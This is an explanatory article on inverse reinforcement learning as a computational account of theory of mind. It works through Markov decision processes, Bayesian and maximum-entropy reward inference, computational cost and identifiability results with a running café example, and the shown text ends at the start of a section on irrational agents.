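# Inverse reinforcement learning as a model of theory of mind, and its limits

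## Theory of mind and the problem of inferring rewards

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict and explain what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the rewards an agent was pursuing from its behaviour. The two ideas developed largely separately, in psychology and computer science. Over the past two decades, some researchers have argued that both describe the same computation, and that a machine could come to understand people by performing it.

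In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger (2019) uses an everyday example to show how much of another person's mind an observer has to model to explain that person's absence. Someone has arranged to meet a friend for coffee but is sitting alone. The friend is scatterbrained, so perhaps she got distracted on the way or has the wrong day. Then the person waiting remembers that the café has a second branch right next to the friend's office and concludes, without hearing from her, that she is probably sitting there and wondering where they are.

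Dana's desire is to have coffee with Ruth, and her belief is that the meeting is at the branch by her office. Together, these lead to her intention to go to that branch. If Ruth ignored beliefs, she would have to explain Dana's absence by Dana's desires alone, and might conclude that Dana did not want to come. In what follows, the actor is the person or machine whose behaviour someone watches, and the observer is whoever infers the mental states behind it.

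### Purpose and belief

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) called inferences about mental states a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because an individual who infers them can predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, outside behind a box, or outside behind a box weighed down with cement blocks. After each tape, the trainer gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

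Premack and Woodruff admitted that this score has more than one possible explanation. Sarah had solved similar problems herself, so she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events. She might also have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done. They pointed out that she would then still be attributing a purpose to him, but not inferring what he knew. They described this as a theory of mind restricted to purpose. Much later work on machines has the same restriction, because its methods infer only rewards.

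Psychologists use the false-belief test to find out whether someone also attributes beliefs to others. Wimmer and Perner (1983) introduced it in *Beliefs about beliefs* for children between three and nine. In a common version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and leaves, and while he is away his mother moves it to a green box. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who goes by where the chocolate really is will answer "green". To answer "blue", the child has to predict Maxi's behaviour from a belief that the child knows to be false. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, write that the ability begins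 to appear at three to four and is not stable until five or six.

Passing or failing the task is weaker evidence about a child's understanding of belief than it seems. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters through a story, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where someone will look, not where they should. A child could fail because of any of these demands, and might also pass for the wrong reason. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments that added a third, red box, which never held the chocolate. Young children then chose the blue box half the time and the red box half the time. We would expect this pattern if they reason that Maxi did not see the move and will therefore look in a wrong place. With two boxes, there is only one wrong place, so a child who reasons this way gives the correct answer and appears to understand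 Maxi's belief.

Thirty years after Sarah's test, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. So at least one other species seems to understand goals without understanding false beliefs, and an observer can make sense of much of what others do from their goals alone.

### The vocabulary of planning

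To turn mind-reading into a computation, one first needs a description of an actor who wants something and plans to get it. The usual choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of decisions taken one after another. The word "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken in it. In the notation of Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, its main parts are these:

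- A set of states *s*, the situations the actor can be in. For Dana, a state could be the street corner where she is standing.
- A set of actions *a*, such as walking one block east or west.
- Transition probabilities *T(s′|s,a)*, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. They make up the world model, and the actor's own version of it may be wrong.
- A reward function *R(s,a)*, which gives a number to each action in each state and stands for how much the actor wants it. Costs are negative rewards.
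- A discount factor *γ*, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 7.29.

A policy, *π(a|s)*, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To choose well, the actor has to look past the immediate reward, and the Q-value does this. It is the total discounted reward that the actor can expect after taking an action and following the policy from then on:

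*Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)*

The sum is over all possible next states *s′*, and *V(s′)* is the total reward the actor can expect from *s′* onward.

Suppose Dana is standing on a street with the office branch one block to the west and the other branch, by the station, three blocks to the east. Each block she walks has a reward of −1, and reaching the branch where she expects Ruth has a reward of 10. The walk is short, so we can ignore discounting. If she expects Ruth at the office branch, walking a block west has a Q-value of 9, and walking a block east has a Q-value of 7 because she would then have to walk two blocks back, making three in total.

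A perfectly rational Dana would always go west. Real people wander, and an observer who allowed for no mistakes would be stuck the first time an actor made one. Most models therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

*P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))*

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled so that those of all the available actions add up to one. The parameter *β* sets how reliably the actor picks the better action. At *β* = 0 Dana chooses at random. She goes west 73% of the time at *β* = 0.5, 88% at *β* = 1 and 98% at *β* = 2. Ruiz-Serra and Harré derive the rule from the principle of maximum entropy, which means that, for a given average Q-value, it assumes as little else about the choice as possible. They also read *β* as the degree of rationality that the observer attributes to the actor. It is part of the observer's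 behavioural model, the assumption about how rewards and beliefs turn into behaviour, and the observer can get it wrong. The rule also covers only random mistakes, which it makes rarer the more reward Dana would lose by them. It does not cover systematic mistakes, such as going to the wrong café because of a mistaken belief.

The remaining piece is Bayes' rule, which says how to revise the probability of an explanation in the light of evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it for goals:

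*P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)*

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any action. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the actor had that goal, which the choice rule gives. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that Dana is heading for the station branch and a 10% chance that she is heading for the office branch, then sees her walk one block west. With *β* = 1, that step has a probability of 88% if she is heading for the office branch and 12% if she is heading for the station branch, so the probability of the office branch rises from 10% to 45%. An observer who thinks Dana walks more erratically, with *β* = 0.5, should raise it only to 23%, because the same step is weaker evidence of her goal if her choices are less reliable.

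Bayes' rule can only divide probability among explanations the observer has thought of. Until Ruth remembered the second branch, she gave the true explanation no probability, and waiting longer could not have raised it. Ruth also can't tell why Dana is going to the office branch just by inferring that she is going there. Dana may prefer that branch, or she may think Ruth is in it.

### From behaviour back to reward

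Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the reverse problem in 1998. In Ruiz-Serra and Harré's account of his formulation, the observer must determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if one is available. Sensory inputs matter because what an agent does depends on what it has been able to perceive. Much of the early work simplified the problem by assuming that the agent knew the true state of the world.

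The first algorithms came two years later, in Ng and Russell's (2000) *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defined IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In two of the cases they treated, the observer knows the actor's whole policy. In a third, more realistic case, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states the actor passed through and the actions taken there. They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that persists in the field. They thought a machine could use the method to learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is optimising, which is close to Ruth's problem.

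Algorithms often work in a loop. They start with a candidate reward function, calculate how an actor with those rewards would behave, compare that with the observed behaviour, and adjust the candidate. To keep the search manageable, many methods describe each state and action by a short list of features and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them, so the algorithm only has to find the weights. For a driver, the features might be speed, distance to the car ahead and time spent in the wrong lane. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as a task in which a competent driver can easily demonstrate how to balance different aims, but it is hard to write down the exact trade-offs. Later methods dropped the assumption that the actor behaves perfectly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer,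 2022) describes the version in its title as the most popular, and that version's choice rule has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality.

Inferring an expert's reward has an advantage over copying the expert, because the reward can still guide action when circumstances change. A machine that copies learns a policy, which specifies what to do in each state. Someone who had memorised Dana's route to the office branch would know to turn left at the bank, but would be lost if roadworks closed the street. An observer who knew that she wanted coffee, and how much she minded walking each block, could work out the detour. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to *Learning from other minds*, a critique of reinforcement learning models of social learning,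 people similarly go beyond which action led to which outcome and readily draw flexible inferences from a single observation. The advantage depends on recovering the right reward, because a wrong one transfers just as easily.

### How the two lines met

Computer scientists were inferring goals from actions well before 1998. Ruiz-Serra and Harré trace the first methods to 1978, the year of Premack and Woodruff's paper. Much of this early work, called plan recognition, used logical descriptions of typical activities to find which plan the observed steps fit. Later probabilistic versions, as Baker and colleagues point out, required the probability of each action under each goal to be specified in advance or estimated from a large set of recorded behaviour. Assuming that the actor plans rationally removes that need, because an observer can then calculate what the actor would do in a place where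 nobody has watched them.

Philosophers and psychologists had reached the same assumption in a different way. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what best serves its desires, given its beliefs. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, reported that one-year-olds already interpret movement this way. In studies of this kind, infants who have seen a shape on a screen take an efficient path to a goal expect it to take an efficient path again after the obstacles change, even if that requires a new movement. A learner that had only copied the original movement, without inferring the goal, would repeat it.

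Infants may be able to explain actions without any notion of a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates this with the chicken that crossed the road. We can say that it crossed to get to the other side, or that it crossed because it wanted to be on the other side. Only the second explanation mentions a mental state. Csibra and Gergely argue that infants first explain actions by their outcomes, and that mentalistic explanations develop from these later.

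Baker and colleagues combined the two lines of research in 2009. They took the infant researchers' scheme, in which the environment and the goal together determine the action, wrote it as a Markov decision process with a Boltzmann choice rule, and inverted it with Bayes' rule. They called this inverse planning and, citing Ng and Russell, noted that it could equally be called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their model assumed that the actor sees everything, so by Premack and Woodruff's standard it still inferred only purpose. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, removed that restriction with a model that also infers what the actor believes and perceives. Two years later Jara-Ettinger proposed treating all of theory of mind as IRL.

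Cognitive scientists and engineers share this mathematics but use it differently. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, observe that cognitive scientists want to explain how a person draws a conclusion from a few observations and extensive background knowledge, while engineers often have large sets of expert demonstrations and want a method that needs little adjustment. A model's success in fitting ten thousand recorded car journeys is therefore weak evidence about how Ruth reasons.

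The proposal raises two questions. The first is whether it describes how people read minds. Apperly (2025) gives a recent reason for doubt, proposing that competent mind-reading means finding mental states that other people would recognise as plausible and appropriate, which makes it as much a matter of coordination with them as of inference. The second is whether inferring rewards, with or without beliefs, is enough for a machine that has to understand people, such as the self-driving car that Langley and colleagues have in mind, which must predict what drivers and pedestrians will do. The answers could differ. IRL might work well for a machine even if people read minds by rougher means, or it might describe human judgement accurately, in which case any machine built to match that judgement would make the same errors.

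## How a planning model is run backwards to infer desires and beliefs

People seem to expect one another to maximize reward and minimize cost, much as planning algorithms do. Because of this similarity, Jara-Ettinger proposes that our mental model of another person's mind is roughly equivalent to a reinforcement learning model. The world model represents the person's beliefs, and the reward function represents their desires. Together these determine the policy, which represents their intentions. When the person acts, the world changes, and what they see of the change alters their beliefs.

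The word "learning" can mislead here, because the framework also covers actors who already know everything about the world and its rewards, as Jara-Ettinger notes. In most of the models below, the actor plans but does not learn.

An observer can run a planning model in two directions. To predict what Dana will do, Ruth guesses Dana's beliefs and desires and simulates the plan that follows from them. To infer what Dana believes and wants, Ruth starts from what Dana did and looks for the beliefs and desires that would have led to it. Ho and Griffiths call the first a forward model and the second an inverse model, and point out that the inverse model contains the forward one. Any error in Ruth's idea of how people plan therefore carries over into her conclusions about what Dana wants.

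### Matching the model to mental states

Researchers disagree about which mental state each part of the model represents. According to Jara-Ettinger, some read the reward function as a goal, some as a desire, and some as an intention that holds only in a particular context.

Whether desires are represented as goals or as rewards affects how much the observer has to work out. The 2009 model by Baker and colleagues inferred goals. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe it as a special case of IRL, in which the observer already knows that every step has a negative reward until the actor reaches the goal, and only has to infer which state is the goal. If Dana could be heading for any of 50 places, Ruth has 50 hypotheses to consider. If rewards stand for desires, Ruth has to consider how much Dana wants to be in each place, and there are infinitely many possible answers. However, what she learns is still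 useful after the trip, because knowing how much Dana likes each café helps Ruth predict where she will go tomorrow much more than knowing that she was heading for the office branch today.

Ruiz-Serra and Harré interpret rewards as desires and sort existing IRL methods by the mental state each one helps to infer. The table applies their scheme to someone choosing a café.

| Part of the model | Mental state | Example |
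|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Desire | How much Dana likes each café's coffee |
| Transition probabilities, in the actor's own version | Belief about what actions lead to | Whether this street leads to the café |
| Probabilities the actor gives to possible states | Belief about how things are | Whether the café is open |
| Discount factor | Preference for sooner over later | How much less a coffee is worth if she has to wait for it |
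| Policy | Intention | Walking to the far café |

A few methods go beyond the first row by also estimating the transition probabilities the actor believes in. Others allow for several intentions by sorting an actor's journeys into groups and inferring a separate reward function for each group. Without this grouping, an observer might average Dana's weekday and weekend walks and infer a desire that explains neither.

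Ruiz-Serra and Harré also point out that the features used to describe a situation are the observer's, and the actor may not share them. In their example, a blind person walks down a street. An observer could explain the route by what is visible along it and predict it fairly well, even though the walker navigates by touch and sound.

### The calculation

The inference takes six steps:

1. List the hypotheses. Each one pairs a possible reward function with a possible belief, and each pair gets a prior probability.
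2. For each pair, solve the planning problem. This gives the Q-value of every action for an actor who has those rewards and that belief.
3. Turn the Q-values into action probabilities with the Boltzmann rule, and multiply together the probabilities of the actions that the observer saw.
4. Multiply the result by the pair's prior probability.
5. Divide by the total over all pairs, so that the probabilities add up to one. These are the posterior probabilities.
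6. To predict the next action, work out its probability under each pair and take the average, weighted by the posterior probabilities.

In symbols, for a reward function *R*, a belief *b* and observed actions *a₁* to *aₙ* in states *s₁* to *sₙ*:

*P(R, b | actions) ∝ P(R, b) × P(a₁|s₁, R, b) × … × P(aₙ|sₙ, R, b)*

In step 2, the actor plans using her own beliefs about the world, even if the observer knows they are false. The calculation can therefore account for mistakes, such as going to the wrong café.

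### A choice between two cafés

Suppose Dana wants to have a coffee alone, and Ruth sees her walk past a near café to a far one. Walking to the near café reduces Dana's utility by 1, and walking to the far one reduces it by 3. Ruth thinks the far café's coffee could be worth 0, 2 or 4 more to Dana than the near café's, and she gives each possibility a prior probability of 1/3.

The extra walk takes 2 off the far café's value, so the far café is worse for Dana by 2, equally good, or better by 2. With *β* = 1, she would choose it with probability 0.12, 0.50 or 0.88. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.5, gives the posterior probabilities 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59. Ruth now thinks it most likely that Dana strongly prefers the far café's coffee.

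Suppose Ruth also thinks there is a 20% chance that Dana mistakenly believes the near café is shut. With that belief, Dana would certainly go to the far café, however good or bad its coffee. Without it, the chance that she would go there is 0.5, the average of the three figures above. The overall chance that Dana goes to the far café is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. After Ruth sees her go there, the probability that Dana holds the mistaken belief rises from 0.20 to 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33.

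| Extra worth of the far café's coffee | Chance of choosing it if Dana thinks both are open | Posterior, beliefs ignored | Posterior, beliefs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Dana did the same thing in both cases, but the evidence for a strong preference became weaker when Ruth considered one more thing that Dana might believe. Beliefs and desires can explain the same action, so as one explanation becomes more plausible, the action is weaker evidence for the other. If Ruth were certain that Dana thought the near café was shut, she would learn nothing from the walk about Dana's taste in coffee.

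Ruth's prediction of what Dana will do next depends on whether she takes Dana's beliefs into account. If she ignores them, she expects Dana to choose the far café again with a probability of 69%, whatever Dana has found out in the meantime. If she includes them, the probability is 80% as long as Dana's belief stays the same, and 63% once Dana has learned that the near café is open.

Seeing the same choice again does little to separate the two explanations. If Dana goes to the far café five times in a row and nothing changes her belief, the probability that she thinks the near one is shut rises to 57%. Ruth learns more if, after the first trip, she sees Dana look in through the near café's open door and then go to the far one anyway. The mistaken belief can no longer explain the new choice, and the probability of the strongest preference rises to 70%.

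Researchers often avoid the trade-off by making an assumption about either beliefs or desires. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a common assumption in economics called rational expectations, under which people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They consider it a strong assumption. Under it, Ruth would take Dana to know that the near café is open, and would have to attribute Dana's long walk to her taste in coffee. Some researchers make an assumption about desires instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game, and inferred from their serves how they believed each serve direction would affect their chances of winning.

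### When the actor is unsure

In the café example, Dana is either sure that the near café is open or sure that it is shut, and only Ruth has doubts. To model an actor who also has doubts, researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends the ordinary decision process with a set of observations the actor might make and the probability of each observation in each state. The actor cannot see the state directly, so she has a belief *b(s)*, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and she updates it with Bayes' rule after each observation.

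Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that the near café is open. From across the road, she sees that its windows are dark. If the windows are dark 90% of the time when it is shut and 20% of the time when it is open, her belief that it is open should fall to 18%. She then chooses the action that does best on average, given that belief.

Ruth now has to infer a belief that is a set of probabilities. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) used a POMDP as the forward model and inferred beliefs and desires together, as does the 2017 model by Baker and colleagues. In Ruiz-Serra and Harré's account of this approach, the actor always knows where she is but may not know other facts about the world, such as which café is open. For each place the actor passes, the observer works out what she could have seen from there, how it would have changed her belief, and what she would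 then have done.

Later actions can also change the observer's view of what someone believed earlier. If Dana walks up to the near café, stops at the door and turns towards the far one, Ruth can conclude that Dana probably thought the near café was open when she set out.

According to Jara-Ettinger, Bayesian inference of this kind comes close to people's judgements in simple two-dimensional displays. But it requires a very full description of the actor's mind. If each of ten cafés may be open or shut, there are 1,024 possible states, and the model has to include the probability Dana assigns to each one. Jara-Ettinger doubts that people represent each other's beliefs in such detail.

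### Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods

Many IRL methods return a single reward function. The café calculation instead assigns a probability to each possibility, as Bayesian IRL does. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach because a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward function. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to one of three states, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An actor who keeps choosing that action could be hoping for any of the three.

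Their method assumes that the actor is trying to earn as much reward as possible, rather than trying things out to see what happens. It also assumes that the actor's policy stays the same over time, which lets the observer multiply the probabilities of separate actions together. If Dana were trying a new café out of curiosity, or tiring of her usual one, an observer using this method would misread her.

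The prior represents what the observer already knows. If she knows nothing, Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating all rewards within some range as equally likely. For an actor heading to a particular place, they suggest a prior that gives most states low rewards and a few states high ones. Ruiz-Serra and Harré see priors as a natural way to represent an observer's preconceptions about a type of person or situation. For example, before seeing Dana take a long walk, Ruth might expect most people to dislike one.

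Unlike a single best guess, a full set of posterior probabilities also shows which explanations go together. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) tested this on a nine-square grid in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simulated actor went to a corner square with a reward of 10, where the task ended, and avoided a square with a reward of −30. After 50 observed steps, the corner's reward could still have been positive or slightly negative, because an actor might go there to collect a reward or to get away from worse squares. The posterior samples showed that a negative reward was possible only if the other squares had negative rewards too.

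An observer sometimes has to act on the actor's behalf before she is certain what the actor wants. Ramachandran and Amir proved that she minimizes expected loss by planning for the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In the café example, the far café's coffee is worth 3.0 more to Dana on average if Ruth ignores Dana's beliefs and 2.7 more if she accounts for them. Both are greater than the extra cost of 2, so if Ruth had to choose for Dana, she should choose the far café either way.

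Maximum-entropy IRL deals mainly with how rewards turn into behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give probabilities to whole routes:

*P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)*

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses three equally good routes from A to B to illustrate the difference between applying the Boltzmann rule at each fork and applying the maximum-entropy rule to whole routes. At the first fork, one road is the third route and the other later splits into the first and second. The fork-by-fork rule gives the third route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum-entropy rule gives each route a third. If a driver takes each route a third of the time, an observer using the fork-by-fork rule would wrongly conclude that she slightly dislikes the third, because the street layout led the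 observer to expect her to take it half the time.

The algorithm finds the reward function by adjusting the weights of features, such as miles of motorway or left turns, until the predicted routes contain as much of each feature as the observed ones. Many sets of route probabilities would produce the same totals. The principle of maximum entropy selects the set that adds no preference beyond what the features require.

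Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the route predicted by the whole-route rule shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, slightly more than the 77.3% for the fork-by-fork rule. A model that always chose the fastest route averaged 72.4%. The models were given each trip's destination, so the results show that they could infer drivers' preferences among roads, but are little evidence of whether they could infer where someone was going.

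Rawat and Rust explain that when actions have uncertain results, the 2008 method makes the inferred actor too fond of risk, because it counts chance events as part of the randomness of a route. The later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the actor's choices. They show that this version is nearly identical to a model that economists had developed separately, in which the actor always makes the best choice but has reasons that the observer cannot see. Bayesian IRL has a similar choice formula but treats variation in choices as error. If Dana occasionally goes to a café that seems worse for her, Ruth cannot tell from the formula alone whether Dana made a mistake or had a reason of her own.

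### The cost of repeated planning

The observer has to solve a planning problem for every hypothesis she considers, and solving even one can take a lot of computation. A standard method repeatedly goes through all the states, updating the value of each. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one pass is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With four actions, that is about four million operations for 1,000 states and about four trillion for a million states. Six features with ten possible values each are enough to produce a million states. Richard Bellman called this rapid growth in states as features are added the curse of dimensionality. Planning on a street map takes less computation than these figures suggest, because each corner leads directly to only a few others.

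The number of hypotheses also grows quickly. The café example has three reward functions and two beliefs, so Ruth has six planning problems to solve. With ten cafés, each of which could have any of five values for Dana, there would be nearly ten million reward functions before Ruth considered beliefs.

Bayesian methods therefore usually work with a sample of reward functions. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, moves from one reward function to a slightly different one and tends to stay where the posterior probability is high. It saves computation by storing the best policy for the current rewards. If that policy is still the best after the rewards change slightly, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, a few more steps of planning usually correct it.

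Even so, the cost rises steeply. Bajgar and colleagues measured how long PolicyWalk took to produce one effective sample, a measure that allows for successive samples being similar to each other. It took 0.86 seconds on a grid of 9 squares, 9 seconds on 36 squares and 246 seconds on 144 squares. Their own method reverses the order of the calculation. It proposes a set of Q-values and works out which rewards would produce them, using the equation for Q-values rearranged:

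*R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)*

This subtraction is enough to compute rewards from Q-values, whereas the reverse requires planning. On the 144 squares, the new method needed 0.77 seconds per effective sample, compared with 18 seconds for a sped-up version of PolicyWalk that Bajgar and colleagues also built.

Even with this saving, training the new method took between 2 and 19 hours on harder tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. AVRIL, an approximate method, finished in 1 to 5 minutes, but its uncertainty estimates were less accurate. On the nine-square grid, its range of likely rewards was so narrow that it almost ruled out the true values for both the goal and the square to avoid. These experiments also inferred only rewards, and an observer who has to infer beliefs as well has many more combinations to consider.

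Ruth, at an empty table, took only a moment to work out where Dana was. If people infer mental states by inverting a planning model, they must avoid most of the computation that inversion requires. Jara-Ettinger suggests that a neural network could learn to propose a few likely explanations quickly, which the full planning model would then check and refine. People may do something similar, since they detect agents quickly and automatically but reason more slowly about those agents' beliefs and desires.

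## Mathematical results on what behaviour can reveal

If several reward functions predict exactly the same walks, Ruth can't work out from Dana's walks which one describes what Dana wants, even with faster computation. A reward function is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could single it out. Most of the mathematical work assumes that the observer already knows the actor's whole policy, which separates this question from the problem of having too few observations. Ruth would then know what Dana does in every situation, so watching her longer would add nothing.

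### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards make a known policy optimal. In each state, the actor's chosen action must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one any other action would lead to. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition like this:

*(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0* for every action *a*

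*R* lists the reward of each state, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P_π* contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the actor's policy, and *P_a* contains those for action *a*. Multiplying *R* by *(I − γP_π)⁻¹* gives the value of each state to someone who keeps following the policy, so the whole expression compares the expected value of the next state after the policy's action with that after action *a*.

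Suppose Dana is either at home or in a café. Every hour she can stay or move to the other place, and she always goes to the café and stays there. If her reward depends only on where she is, Ng and Russell's condition requires only that the café's reward be at least as high as home's. Rewards of 2 for the café and 1 for home meet this condition, and so do 200 and −50.

A reward of zero for both places also fits Dana's behaviour. Someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer any action, so she might do anything, including what Dana does. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out this indifference. An algorithm that always identified indifferent people would have to misclassify some people who do have preferences, because an indifferent person can behave exactly like them.

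Some of the ambiguity comes only from the scale and zero point of the rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it harmless. They use experimental unidentifiability for rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but to different behaviour in some other environment.

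Potential shaping can change the apparent meaning of behaviour much more. It starts from any function *Φ* that gives a number to each state, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

*new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

Over a whole journey, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on the next step. All that remains is −*Φ* of the starting state, which is the same whatever the actor does, so no plan gains on any other. Here is the two-place example with a cost for walking, *γ* = 0.9, *Φ* = 0 at home and *Φ* = 30 in the café:

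| What Dana does for an hour | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walks to the café | −1 | 26 |
| Stays in the café | 2 | −1 |
| Walks home | −1 | −31 |

With the original rewards, Dana enjoys sitting in the café and puts up with the walk. With the shaped rewards, she loves the walk, mildly dislikes the café, and stays only because leaving would be so unpleasant. In both cases, her best plan is to go to the café and stay there. Waiting an hour at home first would lower her total reward by 1.7 in both cases, and leaving the café for an hour would lower it by 5.7. Because these differences are the same, a Boltzmann-rational Dana would also make the same mistakes equally often.

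Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. An observer who only wants to predict or advise Dana in that environment can therefore ignore these differences.

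How much freedom remains depends on the number of states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an actor who chooses by an exponential rule like Boltzmann's, with a parameter *λ* that sets how random the choices are. They proved that the observer can pick any value *v(s)* for each state and will always find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy:

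*R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)*

The two-place example has four unknown rewards. Dana's policy gives only two independent numbers, the probability of staying at home and the probability of staying in the café, so two numbers remain free. In general, there is one free number per state. According to Cao and colleagues, this happens because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy alone does not distinguish the two.

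### Watching the same person in several environments

A change in the environment can distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose roadworks close the street, so that whenever Dana sets off for the café she ends up back at home. Under the original rewards, each attempt reduces her total reward by 1, so she stays in. If the shaped rewards are used instead, each attempt adds 26, so she sets off every hour. Ruth could therefore learn which reward function was wrong by watching Dana during a single morning of roadworks.

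A change in patience can also help distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. If *γ* were 0.99 instead of 0.9, Dana would still go to the café with the original rewards, but with the shaped rewards she would stay at home, because the pleasure of the walk would no longer make up for the long, dull stay afterwards.

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover an actor's rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, from the actor's policies under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for when two environments are too similar. If one potential function in the first environment and another in the second turn the true rewards into the same new rewards, the observer cannot tell the new rewards from the true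 ones.

The result also depends on how the observer describes rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Cao and colleagues let rewards depend only on the state and the action. In the roadworks example, Dana therefore earns the 26 for setting off. If she earned it only for arriving, the shaped rewards would also keep her at home during the roadworks. When rewards can depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor.

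The problem is much easier when the observer can choose the environments. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can set any transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to remove all the experimental ambiguity. For example, suppose Ruth knows which café Dana likes most and which she likes least, and wants to know where a third falls between them. She could repeatedly ask Dana to choose between the third café for certain and a lottery between the best and the worst. Each answer halves the range in which the third café's reward can lie, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Amin and Singh also showed that an observer limited to a fixed list of environments can come close to the best possible strategy by picking the most informative one each time.

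These results all assume that Dana's rewards stay the same across environments and that Ruth knows how each environment works. They also assume that Ruth knows how Dana turns rewards into behaviour. Amin and Singh assume that the actor always behaves optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume that the actor follows a known choice rule.

### When the actor may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the actor is. They model the actor as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy *p(R)* and includes all the actor's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy *π* if *p(R) = π*. The observer knows only *π* and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it.

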